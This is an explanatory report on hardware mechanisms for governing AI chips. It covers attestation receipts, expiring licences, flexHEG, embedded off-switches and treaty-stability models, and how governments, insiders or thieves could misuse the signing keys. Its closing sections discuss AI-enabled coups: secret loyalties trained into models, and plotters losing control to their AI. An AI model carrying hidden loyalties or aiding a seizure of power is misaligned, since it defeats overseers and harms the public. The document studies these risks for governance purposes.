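Receipts could also show that a developer has not trained a forbidden model. Suppose its data centres can do 100 units of work in a month. If receipts for permitted work cover 80 units and the chips attest that they were idle for the other 20, no capacity is left for a secret training run. This works only for chips that the verifier knows about, so Petrie and colleagues also propose monitoring chip factories and keeping a register of powerful chips.

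A developer might still bring in work done elsewhere, disguised as training data. Petrie and colleagues think this problem is probably solvable. They are less confident about preventing a developer from training several models separately, each under the limit, and combining them, though they expect the combined system to perform worse than one large model. No chip can answer some questions about how AI is used. If someone uses AI to look for security holes in a computer system, for example, the calculations may be the same whether they mean to repair the holes or exploit them.

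Some of this exists in early form. According to Petrie and Aarne, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using secure enclaves in 2025 to produce credible records of how a model was trained, though such records are only as reliable as the enclaves that sign them. Developers have also used confidential computing to prototype tests that hide the model from the evaluator and the questions from the model's developer.

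### Why an off-switch needs an expiring licence

A regulator who learns that a chip is in the wrong place, or that a model is over the limit, still has to persuade or force the owner to stop. An operating licence would give the regulator control over the chip itself. The licence might cover all work, or only very large training runs.

A more obvious design, a chip that shuts down when it receives a signed order, would be easy to defeat because the owner controls the building and can unplug the network cable. The order would then never arrive, and the chip would keep running. A stronger signature on the order would not help, because the owner doesn't need to forge anything to block it.

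With an expiring licence, the chip stops unless it receives a signed renewal. Blocking the renewal only makes the chip stop sooner. To keep it running, the owner would have to forge a renewal, which is infeasible without the secret key. Petrie and colleagues conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. Their argument assumes that the owner can't remove the check from the chip. The chip must also tell a new licence from an old one, which it can do by generating a nonce for each renewal. It also needs a clock or counter that the owner can't set back.

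The length of the licence determines how quickly the switch works. If licences last 30 days, a chip whose owner has just renewed can run for another 30 days after the authority decides to stop it. Daily licences would cut this to a day, but an honest owner would lose use of the chip if the connection to the authority failed for more than a day.

Petrie and Aarne think manufacturers could add a licence check to some existing chips through a firmware update, and that a regulator could renew a licence only after receiving satisfactory records of the chip's recent work. The regulator could then enforce rules too complicated for the chip to check. The update would be fairly quick to deploy, but someone with physical access to a chip can sometimes make it accept unsigned firmware, which could omit the licence check.

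If a chip restricts itself whenever a location check can't confirm that it is near an approved landmark, whoever runs the landmarks could disable the chip by not answering it. This is one of several ways a government could abuse these mechanisms.

### The flexHEG design

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would combine reporting and enforcement. Petrie and colleagues described the system in an April 2025 study for ARIA, a British government research funding agency. Each AI chip and its memory would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt the data, sign receipts and block work that breaks a rule.

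If the rule limited training to 100 units, for example, the guarantee processor would block the AI chip from combining two results whose receipts totaled 110. Other rules could require periodic safety tests during training, or let a finished model run only on approved chips with particular safeguards in place. An owner could also voluntarily accept a rule for a fixed period and prove to others that no one could remove it early.

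The enclosure is meant to stop the physical attacks that have defeated secure enclaves. It would erase the secret keys if it detected an attempt to open it, and it could also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip. This mechanism would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Petrie and Aarne explain that an enclosure that shows signs of tampering could be enough for an inspector who only wants to check past work. Enforcing a promise about future work requires one that disables the chip, because a government that has openly abandoned a treaty won't care whether inspectors notice the damage.

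The guarantee processor would accept rule changes only through firmware updates signed by specified parties. These might be the chip's owner alone, a single state, or a group of states that must approve each change together. To make sure that owners install new rules and security fixes, the processor could block the AI chip after too long without an update, such as three months. The deadline would act much like an operating licence. If the signers stopped issuing updates, every chip would stop within that time unless it could fall back on a baseline ruleset, a minimum set of work that is always allowed.

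David Dalrymple, who conceived flexHEG and co-wrote the study, had originally wanted a more private design in which the chip would enforce its rules by itself and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. In the study, he and his co-authors judged this probably infeasible for early versions. A chip can't detect malicious intent, and nobody could yet trust new enclosures without occasional inspections. Those inspections require a register of owners and locations.

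The study describes a design, and Petrie and colleagues expect that developing strong enough physical security could alone take several years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need 1–4 years to build flexHEG into all leading chips, and that these chips would take another 2.7–3.9 years to replace older ones at the frontier of AI. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, the change would not have been complete before the end of 2028. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which by their estimate would have required adding parts to existing servers or updating the servers' firmware. Both are easier to defeat than circuits built into the chip.

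### Ten thousand locks on one chip

If an attacker gets past flexHEG's enclosure and disables the guarantee processor, the AI chip can run without restrictions. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) proposes to avoid this by placing thousands of tiny circuits, called security blocks, across the AI chip itself. Each would check licences independently and control some small but essential operation, such as sending data left or right according to its address. A few faulty operations would spoil the whole calculation, so an attacker would have to defeat nearly every block without damaging the circuits around it.

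Each block keeps a usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the licence issuer, which returns a signed licence valid only for that number. The block then increases its allowance, and each operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work until another licence arrives. The block doesn't need a clock because it counts operations. Since the allowance starts at zero at power-on, a stolen chip that has been unplugged won't work again without a new licence.

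The circuits would be small. Petrie estimates about 40,000 transistors for each block, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million. That is 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022.

The main version of the design also has no secret on the chip for an attacker to extract, because the blocks only check signatures, which takes only the issuer's public key. That key is part of the circuit, so nobody could replace it if the signature method turned out to be weak. Petrie would therefore mix blocks that use different methods, including some that use no cryptography, which is a sensible precaution given the recent discoveries about cryptography now in use.

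This is still a proposal. Petrie designed it mainly to resist a private group with about a billion dollars that wants to secretly unlock 10,000 or more chips. A state that helps design or manufacture the chips is much harder to resist, so Petrie would take apart a sample of finished chips to look for hidden changes. The paper leaves open who should issue the licences.

### Promises between rivals

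Petrie and colleagues want these mechanisms mainly because rival states might like to slow down but can't trust each other to do so. Each could let the other inspect its data centres, but this might reveal its technical secrets. Receipts could show that both sides were keeping to a limit without revealing how either trained its models. If several states had to sign each change to the rules, even the most powerful would find it hard to abandon the agreement alone, although one with its own chip factories could eventually build unrestricted chips.

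They give rough conditions under which such an agreement would last. Others must detect cheating soon enough that it offers at most a 75% chance of winning the race. States must see at least a 10% chance that an uncontrolled race would end in catastrophe, and must not value winning at much more than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. A simplified calculation gives nearly the same threshold. If the existing balance is worth 1, and losing or a catastrophe is worth 0, cheating is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so a state would gain almost nothing by it.

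The result depends heavily on what governments believe. A government that put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and valued winning at twice the existing balance would expect cheating to be worth 0.99 × 0.75 × 2, or about 1.49 times the existing balance, and would cheat. Attestation can reduce the chance that cheating succeeds, but it can't change a government's view of how dangerous the race is. Petrie and colleagues accept that a comprehensive agreement is very unlikely unless the major states come to see AI as comparable to nuclear weapons.

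Proponents also argue that verification would allow more trade. If the United States could confirm that chips stay where it sent them, it could sell to countries it would otherwise refuse because of the risk of smuggling. CAIS Action Fund makes this case for the Chip Security Act, and Petrie and colleagues expect that stronger protections could open new markets. The argument is reasonable for countries that the United States distrusts only as possible smuggling routes. It is weaker for buyers in China, because the Act's supporters want to pass it alongside other bills that would further restrict China's access to AI chips.

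## What could a state do with the keys?

A state can use the secret keys in a chip without making the chip. It can have manufacturers build in a key that it holds, or order a company to use a key that the company already controls. The United States tried both well before anyone proposed operating licences for AI chips.

### Clipper's divided keys

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with a wiretap order decrypt them. The government would keep a copy of each chip's unique key, an arrangement called key escrow. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described the programme as voluntary and said it gave police no new authority to listen to anyone.

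To prevent abuse, the government planned to split its copy of each key between two agencies. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) named them as the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology and a division of the Treasury. Police would have to send both agencies a written request that gave the chip's serial number and certified that the wiretap was lawful.

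Blaze (2011) explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that police would combine the two parts by "exclusive-or", which gives 1 where two strings of bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 0110 and 1010 give 1100. Someone who has only 0110 learns nothing about the result, because the missing part could turn it into any four-bit key. A thief who stole one agency's part would therefore be no closer to decrypting a call.

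But both agencies answered to the same president. The split protected callers against a burglar or a dishonest official at one agency, and much less against an administration willing to misuse both.

Clipper failed before anyone learned how well the split worked. AT&T was the only company to build a full product around it, a telephone attachment that cost over $1,000. The company had planned to sell a version without escrow, but the government persuaded it to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy a significant quantity. In 1994 Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found an easy way to use Clipper's encryption without the government being able to decrypt the result. He thinks the scheme would have failed even without this flaw. A database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves, and Clipper required a special chip just as software was making encryption almost free.

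For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 people involved in the dispute and concluded that the decisive objection was commercial. American technology companies argued that foreign customers would not buy products that the US government could unlock. In 1997 the OECD declined to support key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer when Clipper began, told Jarvis and Martin that nobody had looked closely at the companies' claim. He suggested that the keys for products sold in Turkey could have stayed in Turkey, under Turkish courts. That might have worked, but Turkish buyers would still have had to trust that the US government had not kept a copy.

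Foreign customers could refuse Clipper because they could get encryption elsewhere, but buyers of AI chips have less choice. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that a few companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, dominate the design and manufacture of these chips. A boycott of chips with unwelcome keys would probably take years to have the effect that refusing Clipper had.

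### The order to sign software for the FBI

In 2016 the FBI had a warrant to search the iPhone of one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. It did not have the passcode, and the phone could erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California issued its *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*. The order required Apple to disable the erasing, let the FBI enter guesses electronically and remove any delay that the software added between them. If the passcode had four digits, a computer would have had only 10,000 combinations to try.

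The judge suggested that Apple do this by supplying a signed software file that contained the phone's unique identifier, so that it would run only on that phone. If the FBI had written the software itself, the iPhone would have rejected it because it lacked Apple's signature. The FBI did not need a copy of Apple's signing key as long as a court could make Apple use it.

In *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), Apple refused, saying that nobody could guarantee the software would stay limited to one case and comparing it to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks. The comparison overstates what a thief could do with the file, since changing the phone identifier in it would invalidate the signature and other iPhones would reject it. But Apple could easily have signed another copy for another phone, and a court that had ordered this once might order it again. Apple also feared that the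 government would later demand software that intercepted messages or switched on a microphone. The phone could not have blocked such software, because it accepts whatever Apple signs.

Two cases involving Apple left open whether an American court can force a company to defeat the security of its own product. In the first, the government said on 28 March that it had got into the phone without Apple's help, and the judge cancelled the order the next day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. A New York judge had meanwhile refused a similar request about another iPhone, ruling that the All Writs Act, the 1789 law the government relied on in both cases, did not permit such an order (Orenstein 2016). The government appealed, but someone then supplied the passcode, according to the Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*.

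Apple could at least argue its case in public. Jarvis and Martin mention that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government used covert legal orders to get customers' data from communications companies. A chip maker that received a covert order to sign firmware might have to comply without telling its customers, and the signature would look the same as any other.

### China's complaint about the H20

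In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that someone could use the chips to track users or disable the chips remotely. Nvidia denied that the chips had any backdoors.

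CSIS offers no evidence that they did. Both sides also had other reasons for what they said. Nvidia had regained permission to sell the H20 to China only weeks earlier, while Beijing wanted to promote Chinese chip makers and had already used American export controls to justify investing in them. A Chinese customer would have found it hard to check who was right, because attestation would not have settled the question and examining the firmware and circuits independently would have taken extensive laboratory work.

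CSIS compares the dispute to Clipper and fears that location checks under the Chip Security Act would give foreign competitors a similar selling point. It also notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because they worry that the US could control the jets through their software. In both cases, suspicion alone caused trouble for the seller, so a state that could disable exported chips might lose customers even if it never did so.

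### Four ways to misuse control of AI chips

Suppose AI chips need operating licences, and a government either issues them or can give orders to the company that does. It could refuse to renew the licences of a newspaper's cloud provider, or of a company competing with a favoured one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists suppression of competitors and politically motivated denial of computing among the dangers of hardware controls. Because licences expire, the government would not have to order anyone to shut down. It could blame a technical fault or a slow review, and a small company might go bankrupt before it could prove otherwise.

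Some controls make it harder to target particular customers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the flexHEG study, consider a chip that works only near an approved landmark server. The server's owner could choose where chips work but could not single out a particular customer's chips. However, states that controlled the rules could still target a rival without naming it, by slowing down a type of chip or model used mainly by that rival.

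A government could also exempt itself. If it issues the licences, it can issue them to its own secret projects. Under an international agreement that let any one member extend the life of old rules, a government could publicly sign a stricter rule, then secretly extend the old one for some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer rule existed. Other members could require every chip to attest to its firmware, but the government might claim that the chips that didn't had been lost in transit.

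A government could also use reporting for more than its original purpose. If it collected training records to check a safety limit, it might start using them to learn which companies were close to a valuable product, or which researchers were studying something it disliked. Gomes cites Vipra's argument that surveillance technologies tend to acquire new uses, which makes such reuse likely. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could let governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activity. If the government controlled the key that signs firmware, it could also change what the chips recorded.

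Finally, a government could disable chips that it had allowed a foreign country to buy. O'Gara and colleagues suggest deactivating smuggled chips in countries under export controls, but the same mechanism would work against lawful buyers in a diplomatic dispute. If licences lasted 30 days, an exporting state could threaten to shut down an ally's data centres within a month, disrupting any hospitals and banks that depended on them. Gomes cites Heim, who expects a remote off-switch to deter even allied buyers.

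That loss of business is a restraint, as Clipper showed. The restraint is probably weakest in a war or severe crisis, when a government cares less about next year's exports and has more to gain from stopping an enemy's computers.

### Refusing to sign

If several states must all sign each change to flexHEG's rules, any one of them can use the rules' expiry date to coerce the others, a danger Aarne and Petrie describe. Suppose the approvers are A, B and C, and the current rules expire on 31 March. A announces that it will not sign the next set unless B gives way in a trade dispute. If B refuses and A carries out its threat, every chip locks on 1 April. A's own chips lock too, so the threat is most believable if A has few of them or has secretly found a way to keep them running.

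The approvers could agree that fewer signatures are enough to extend the existing rules unchanged, but every choice has a drawback:

| Signatures needed for an extension | Who can make all the chips lock? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Any one approver | One approver can demand concessions from the other two |
| Two | Any two approvers together | Two approvers can make demands of the third |
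| One | Only all three together | One approver can secretly keep using rules that the others have replaced |

Some people might welcome the first arrangement because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, a veto would mean AI development could continue only with the consent of every major power. Countries that were behind could use it to demand a share of the benefits or greater safety, which is a defensible aim if the risks are global. But A could also use its veto to stop the chips over tariffs, and the other approvers may be unable to tell whether it really cares about safety or tariffs.

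### Escaping alone

An approver could do more damage if it first removed the limits on its own chips. Suppose A discovers a flaw that lets it do this quickly to a large number of them. It keeps the flaw secret and starts training a model that the rules forbid. When B and C find out, they want to lift the limits on their own chips and catch up, but the change needs A's signature, which A withholds. If A can also block extensions, B's and C's chips will stop altogether when the current rules expire.

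B and C would then have to find a flaw of their own or manufacture chips without the restrictions. Either could take long enough for A to build a decisive lead. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility alone could make shared rules unacceptable to many of the states whose participation matters most.

If A had stolen B's and C's signing keys, it could, without needing a flaw, sign permissive firmware in all three names and install it only in its own data centres. An inspector who requested attestations from those chips would see an unfamiliar fingerprint, unless A had also found a way to forge the reports.

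Agreements that rely on reporting alone are less exposed to this danger. If A cheats and B notices, B can immediately use its own chips without asking for a signature. But everyone has unrestricted chips ready to use, so the agreement could collapse into a sudden and dangerous race. Aarne and Petrie still expect reporting alone to be more stable in most cases, if it can address the risks that led to the agreement. Forged reports would weaken this advantage by giving A more time before anyone noticed.

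### When cheating pays

Aarne and Petrie's model of whether two rivals would keep an agreement can also show what control of the keys would change. With the agreement worth 1, and defeat or catastrophe worth 0, it needs three numbers:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the first state to defect wins, if there is no catastrophe.

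The agreement is stable if defecting first is worth less than keeping it:

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Their illustrative value of 1.5 for U(W) is a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources strictly by their amount might put winning between 2 and 10, while one content with its present position would put it near 1. They set P(doom) at 0.1, starting from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers in which the median researcher saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They assume an uncoordinated race would be more dangerous than that.

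With these values, the first two terms multiply to 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so the agreement is stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or about 0.74. If the other side detects cheating almost at once, this chance should be close to 0.5. Defecting is then worth 0.675, and a rational state would keep the agreement.

Aarne and Petrie's formula can be extended to the case of captured keys, which they do not calculate themselves. Suppose, as an example, that the keys let the defector hold back its rival enough to raise the defector's own chance of winning to 0.9. Defecting is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.2, which makes it the better choice. The rival's expected value falls from 1 to 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.14. The defector would be deterred only if it believed that the race had at least a 26% chance of ending in catastrophe, instead of 10%.

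The temptation to defect could be greater than the model implies. The model assumes that defection starts a dangerously hasty race, but a state that had stopped its rival's chips would have nobody to race against and could be careful. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state with a very large lead could give up some of it for safety, which their model leaves out. On the other hand, a nuclear power that suddenly lost its AI chips might attack, and the defector would have to include that risk in its estimate of P(doom). Nobody can measure these quantities well enough to rely on the exact threshold. The model is more useful for showing that an agreement becomes less stable as control of the keys gives the first defector a bigger advantage.

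### How much power would the keys add?

Aarne and Petrie accept that governments could abuse a worldwide system for controlling computation, but they give several reasons to think the added danger is limited. One is that a chip that only reports cannot stop anyone from doing anything. Its owner knows what it is reporting and can refuse an illegal demand.

The chip itself does not force its owner to report, but a government can penalise owners who refuse. Schoen made the same point about PCs in 2003, when defenders of attestation called it voluntary. Whoever controls the firmware key may also be able to turn reporting into enforcement by adding a licence check to a chip sold without one. The claim that attestation is voluntary is convincing only where owners can decline updates and still use their chips, and where the law protects those who refuse to report.

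Aarne and Petrie also argue that information technology already makes surveillance fairly easy for a government that wants it. An autocracy that can read its citizens' messages and send police to a data centre gains little from signed hardware reports. They would limit enforcement to specialised AI chips and exclude personal phones and computers.

This argument is largely persuasive about surveillance at home. It applies much less to chips abroad, where a government cannot send its police but could still refuse to renew a licence. It also doesn't cover democracies that later elect someone worse. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, warned the US Senate in 1996 that a future government with the wrong technology could watch every move its opponents made. Jarvis and Martin quote him as saying that such a government "could very well be the last government we ever elect". Clipper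 was a proposal from an elected government with a plausible reason for wanting access.

Aarne and Petrie's last reply is that they expect only very alarmed governments to adopt something like flexHEG. Such governments would impose some kind of control anyway, and without special hardware it would probably be more intrusive and less international.

A country that can buy chips with hardware-enforced conditions may be better off than one that an export ban stops from buying any. But a ban takes effect before a country has built anything around the chips, whereas a licence can run out after its companies and public services have come to depend on them. Export bans and hardware controls can also coexist, as supporters of the Chip Security Act intend.

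Governments probably also wouldn't need to be extremely alarmed to adopt such hardware. Concern about smuggling was enough to bring Nvidia's location software into wide use. Controls could accumulate this way, each with a modest justification, without the debate about catastrophic risk that Aarne and Petrie expect to come first.

Alarmed governments do not always turn to something cruder, either. The FBI wanted to prohibit encryption that it could not read, but after key escrow failed, the United States relaxed its export rules on encryption instead. Blaze cites the government's latest annual report at the time, which recorded encryption in just 6 of 3,194 wiretaps. Encryption had not kept police from the evidence in any of the six, because investigators had found other ways to get it, often from the computers at either end of the conversation. Encryption has since become much more common,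 as the FBI discovered in San Bernardino, and an AI catastrophe could be far worse than a failed wiretap. But the precedent makes it hard to assume that a government denied the keys would do something worse.

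## What could an insider or thief do with the keys?

A government can order a company to use its keys, but an employee or a thief might use them without the company knowing. Organisations with important keys therefore try to prevent anyone from copying them or from using them alone.

### How organisations guard a signing key

The usual protection against copying is a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates a secret key and keeps it inside, so a hacker who copies every disk in the company doesn't get the key. To sign a file, staff send its hash to the HSM, which returns a signature.

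A hardware security module (HSM) signs whatever an authorised user submits. An employee with permission to use it, or a hacker who has taken over that employee's account, can get a valid signature on malicious firmware without seeing the key.

Someone with a copy of the key can sign files on their own computer for years without leaving any trace in the company's logs, whereas someone misusing an HSM needs continued access to it, and the company can log each signature. Cutting off that access stops the misuse, although the files already signed stay valid until someone revokes them.

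Organisations make misuse harder by separating duties so that, for example, the programmer who writes an update can't also approve and sign it. For their most important keys, some hold key ceremonies, where several people must be present and witnesses check each step. Well-documented ceremonies protect the root key of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses. The key lets computers check that nobody has forged the system's answers.

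ICANN, the organisation that manages this key, relies on volunteers from the technical community. *Root Zone KSK ceremony* (Filip, 2023) describes two groups of seven officers, with at least three officers attending each ceremony. ICANN holds four ceremonies a year, alternating between Virginia and California, and films them all. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one volunteer describes holding a physical key to an inner box, while other people hold the keys to the safe around it. ICANN's staff sign from a script, and the volunteers never handle the secret key itself.

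But the volunteers can't stop ICANN's staff from using the key. The Internet Society (2015) explains that the HSM and the smart cards that activate it are in the same building so that ICANN can sign in an emergency. Staff could drill open the boxes, tear the tamper-evident bags and use the cards. The volunteers would discover this when they next inspected the bags. Each site has only two ceremonies a year, so if no camera or alarm detected the staff, discovery could take about six months, much longer than malicious firmware might need to do its damage.

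### Reading government email with a stolen key

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft signs a token that the mail server accepts as proof of identity. In 2023 a hacking group with links to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to sign its own tokens. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government investigation, the key was meant only for consumer accounts. A flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for organisations too, so the group could have opened almost any mailbox on the service.

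The group targeted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023, through an alert it had built from a log available only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft hadn't noticed the intrusion. It had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but it replaced these keys by hand and stopped doing so in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. Microsoft had no automatic warning about old keys.

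Discovering the theft was harder for Microsoft than revoking the key. Microsoft invalidated the key within two weeks of the State Department's call. Once it knew which key to revoke, it could act quickly because it ran the servers that checked the tokens. The hackers almost immediately went back to phishing.

Nine months later, after pursuing 46 hypotheses, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the key was stolen. The same group had broken into Microsoft's network in 2021, so the group may have had the key for two years. Microsoft's leading theory was that staff errors had let the key leave the secure system where it belonged, which is the kind of mistake an HSM should prevent.

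The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It recommended that cloud companies store keys in HSMs or similar isolated systems, replace them automatically, log all access to them, and keep those logs for at least two years after a key expires. The Board also described Google's practice of recording many of the login credentials it issues in a database, so that a forged credential has no matching entry.

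### PC keys that were hard to replace

In March 2023 a gang called Money Message announced that it had stolen 1.5 terabytes of data from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and demanded $4 million, according to Computing's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked after MSI hack, report*. MSI confirmed the attack in April, and the gang began publishing the data soon afterwards.

*Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), by the firmware security company Binarly, reported that the leaked data included firmware signing keys for 57 MSI products and Boot Guard keys for 166 products. Boot Guard is an Intel feature that checks a PC's firmware before running it. Intel told BleepingComputer that manufacturers generate these keys and that they are not Intel's own signing keys. Binarly also found another key from the leak in devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller companies. It checked the firmware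 on MSI's website and found no sign that the hackers had planted anything there.

The manufacturer burns the fingerprint of its Boot Guard key into the PC's hardware, and nobody can change it afterwards. In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, Matrosov and Pagani (2025) say this is why devices remain vulnerable years after a leak. MSI could make new products with new keys, but it couldn't revoke the old keys on machines already sold.

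The PKfail vulnerability, disclosed in 2024, began with a mistake rather than a theft. American Megatrends included test versions of the Platform Key, the top key in Secure Boot, in the firmware code it supplies to PC makers. The test keys carried labels such as "DO NOT TRUST", and PC makers were supposed to replace them, but many didn't. Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) found that the secret half of one test key had been on a public website, almost unnoticed, for at least four months, in a file with a four-character password.

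The affected firmware dates from May 2012 to June 2024. A public warning about the problem appeared in 2016. The number of affected releases fell for several years and then rose again, which Binarly took as a sign that companies had forgotten the problem. Binarly first listed almost 850 devices, and Candid.Technology's *PKfail flaw affects 972 devices, 791 firmware* gives a later total of 972 models. In *PKfail Two Months Later*, Pagani (2024) reported finding test keys in medical devices, cash machines and voting machines.

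An attacker needs administrator-level access to an affected machine to use the leaked key. The key then lets the attacker install malware that starts before the operating system and may remain after the system is reinstalled.

Replacing a Platform Key generally requires a firmware update from the PC's manufacturer, and some machines no longer get updates. The CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) records Intel's response that it no longer supported the affected products. The firmware also had no automatic check to reject a key labelled "DO NOT TRUST". By October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found almost no new firmware with the problem that year, so manufacturers seem to have learned from it.

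Server processors have had a similar failure. Matrosov and Pagani cite Google researchers who found that AMD had protected updates to its processors' internal code with an example key printed in a US government publication. AMD reused the key in several processor generations. Because the key was public, attackers could create updates that the processors would accept, even if AMD kept its own copy in an HSM.

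### What the same failures would mean for AI chips

Someone with the right key could forge an attestation, sign an update for selected machines or shut down chips on a large scale. These actions differ greatly in how noticeable and how reversible they would be.

| Misuse | Who would notice? | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forged attestation | Perhaps nobody, without an inspection or a comparison with the vendor's records | Verifiers can reject the key, but can't undo a forbidden training run |
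| Signed update for selected machines | Possibly the owner, but not the owners of other machines | Clean firmware may repair the chips, but can't recover a stolen model |
| Mass lockout | Everyone affected, as soon as the chips stop | Usually, if the issuer can sign new licences and the attacker hasn't permanently damaged the chips |

A forged attestation is similar to a forged login token but may be harder to catch. The hackers who used forged tokens had to open the State Department's mailboxes, which left entries in a log the department could read. If an AI company forges reports about its own chips, the inspector receives only those reports, and their signatures are all valid.

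An insider at a chip maker might prefer to sign a covert firmware update, which could copy a customer's model or understate the amount of training in the receipts it issues. A signer can restrict software to one device, as the FBI asked Apple to do, so other customers would receive normal firmware and have no reason to complain. O'Gara and colleagues note that only a handful of developers work at the frontier of AI, so an attacker would need few targets. An outside thief would also have to get the update onto the chips, whereas an employee may already control the system that delivers it.

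The targeted customer could detect the change if it knew the correct firmware's fingerprint. But if it accepts any firmware signed with the chip maker's key, it will accept the malicious version too.

A thief with a stolen licence key could issue licences and sell them to owners of smuggled or stolen chips, but he couldn't lock anyone's chips with the key alone. To do that, he would have to either stop the real issuer from renewing licences, perhaps by destroying its key, or sign firmware that refuses to work. If licences last 30 days and their expiry dates are evenly spread, a failure at the issuer would stop 3,000 chips a day in a cluster of 90,000, and everyone would soon know. The issuer could recover with a backup key, but each backup is another copy for thieves to look for.

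The design of the chip determines whether the issuer can recover from the theft. In Petrie's proposal for thousands of small locks, the issuer's public key is built into the circuit. A thief with the matching secret key could keep those chips running for as long as they lasted, much as leaked Boot Guard keys still work on old PCs. If firmware could change the public key, the issuer could replace it after a theft, but so could anyone who controlled the firmware signing key.

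### Seizing power with few collaborators

These crimes would be more dangerous if whoever committed them could use AI to take over a country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group do this. Even dictators have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Many coups have failed because enough of these people refused to help. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

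Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen, which depend on control of computing to different degrees:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. This depends mainly on his authority over the army and government. A licence issuer could still interfere by shutting down the data centres that run the systems, so he would have a reason to capture its keys first.
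- Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which would remain after the government or army adopted them. This requires access to training. Attestation could confirm which model was running, but not that the model was free of hidden loyalties.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design. Control of computing matters most here. Someone with the keys to AI chips could exempt his own data centres from the rules and shut down those of rivals who might have caught up or defended themselves.

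A small number of people may already control the keys. To misuse the Domain Name System's root key, a conspirator would only have to win over a few people in one building.

That still falls far short of taking over a country. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) replies to arguments of this kind that concentrated power doesn't by itself lead to catastrophe, and that anyone predicting one has to explain how the power would become harmful and why the usual means of correction would fail. This is a strong reply to predictions of a coup by mass lockout, because everyone would notice, and police could arrest the people at the licence issuer and restore service. It is weaker against secret loyalties or quiet updates, because courts and police can't correct something they don't know about. The same work also warns that spreading powerful AI more widely isn't automatically safe, since it may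 be harder to monitor.

The argument also depends on AI being able to replace soldiers and officials, and on governments letting it do so before they have adequate safeguards. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson estimates the risk at about 10% over 30 years. That figure is a judgement, but it is high enough to affect how a society should guard its keys.

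Another objection is that the plotters might lose control to their own AI instead of gaining power themselves. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the leader of such a coup would have to trust AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control them, because most people would oppose his plans. This risk could deter cautious plotters, but it makes the attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

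### Why an honest monitor attracts thieves

Even if an international body that monitors AI chips never abused its position, its keys and records would still be valuable to others. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Google linked the hackers in the Microsoft case to earlier attacks on organisations that held other people's secrets. In the 2009 attacks on Google and other companies, they looked for where companies kept their keys and for the engineers who worked on login systems. In 2011 they stole keys from RSA, a security company whose login devices tens of millions of people used. One theft from such a company could help attackers break into the systems of many of its customers.

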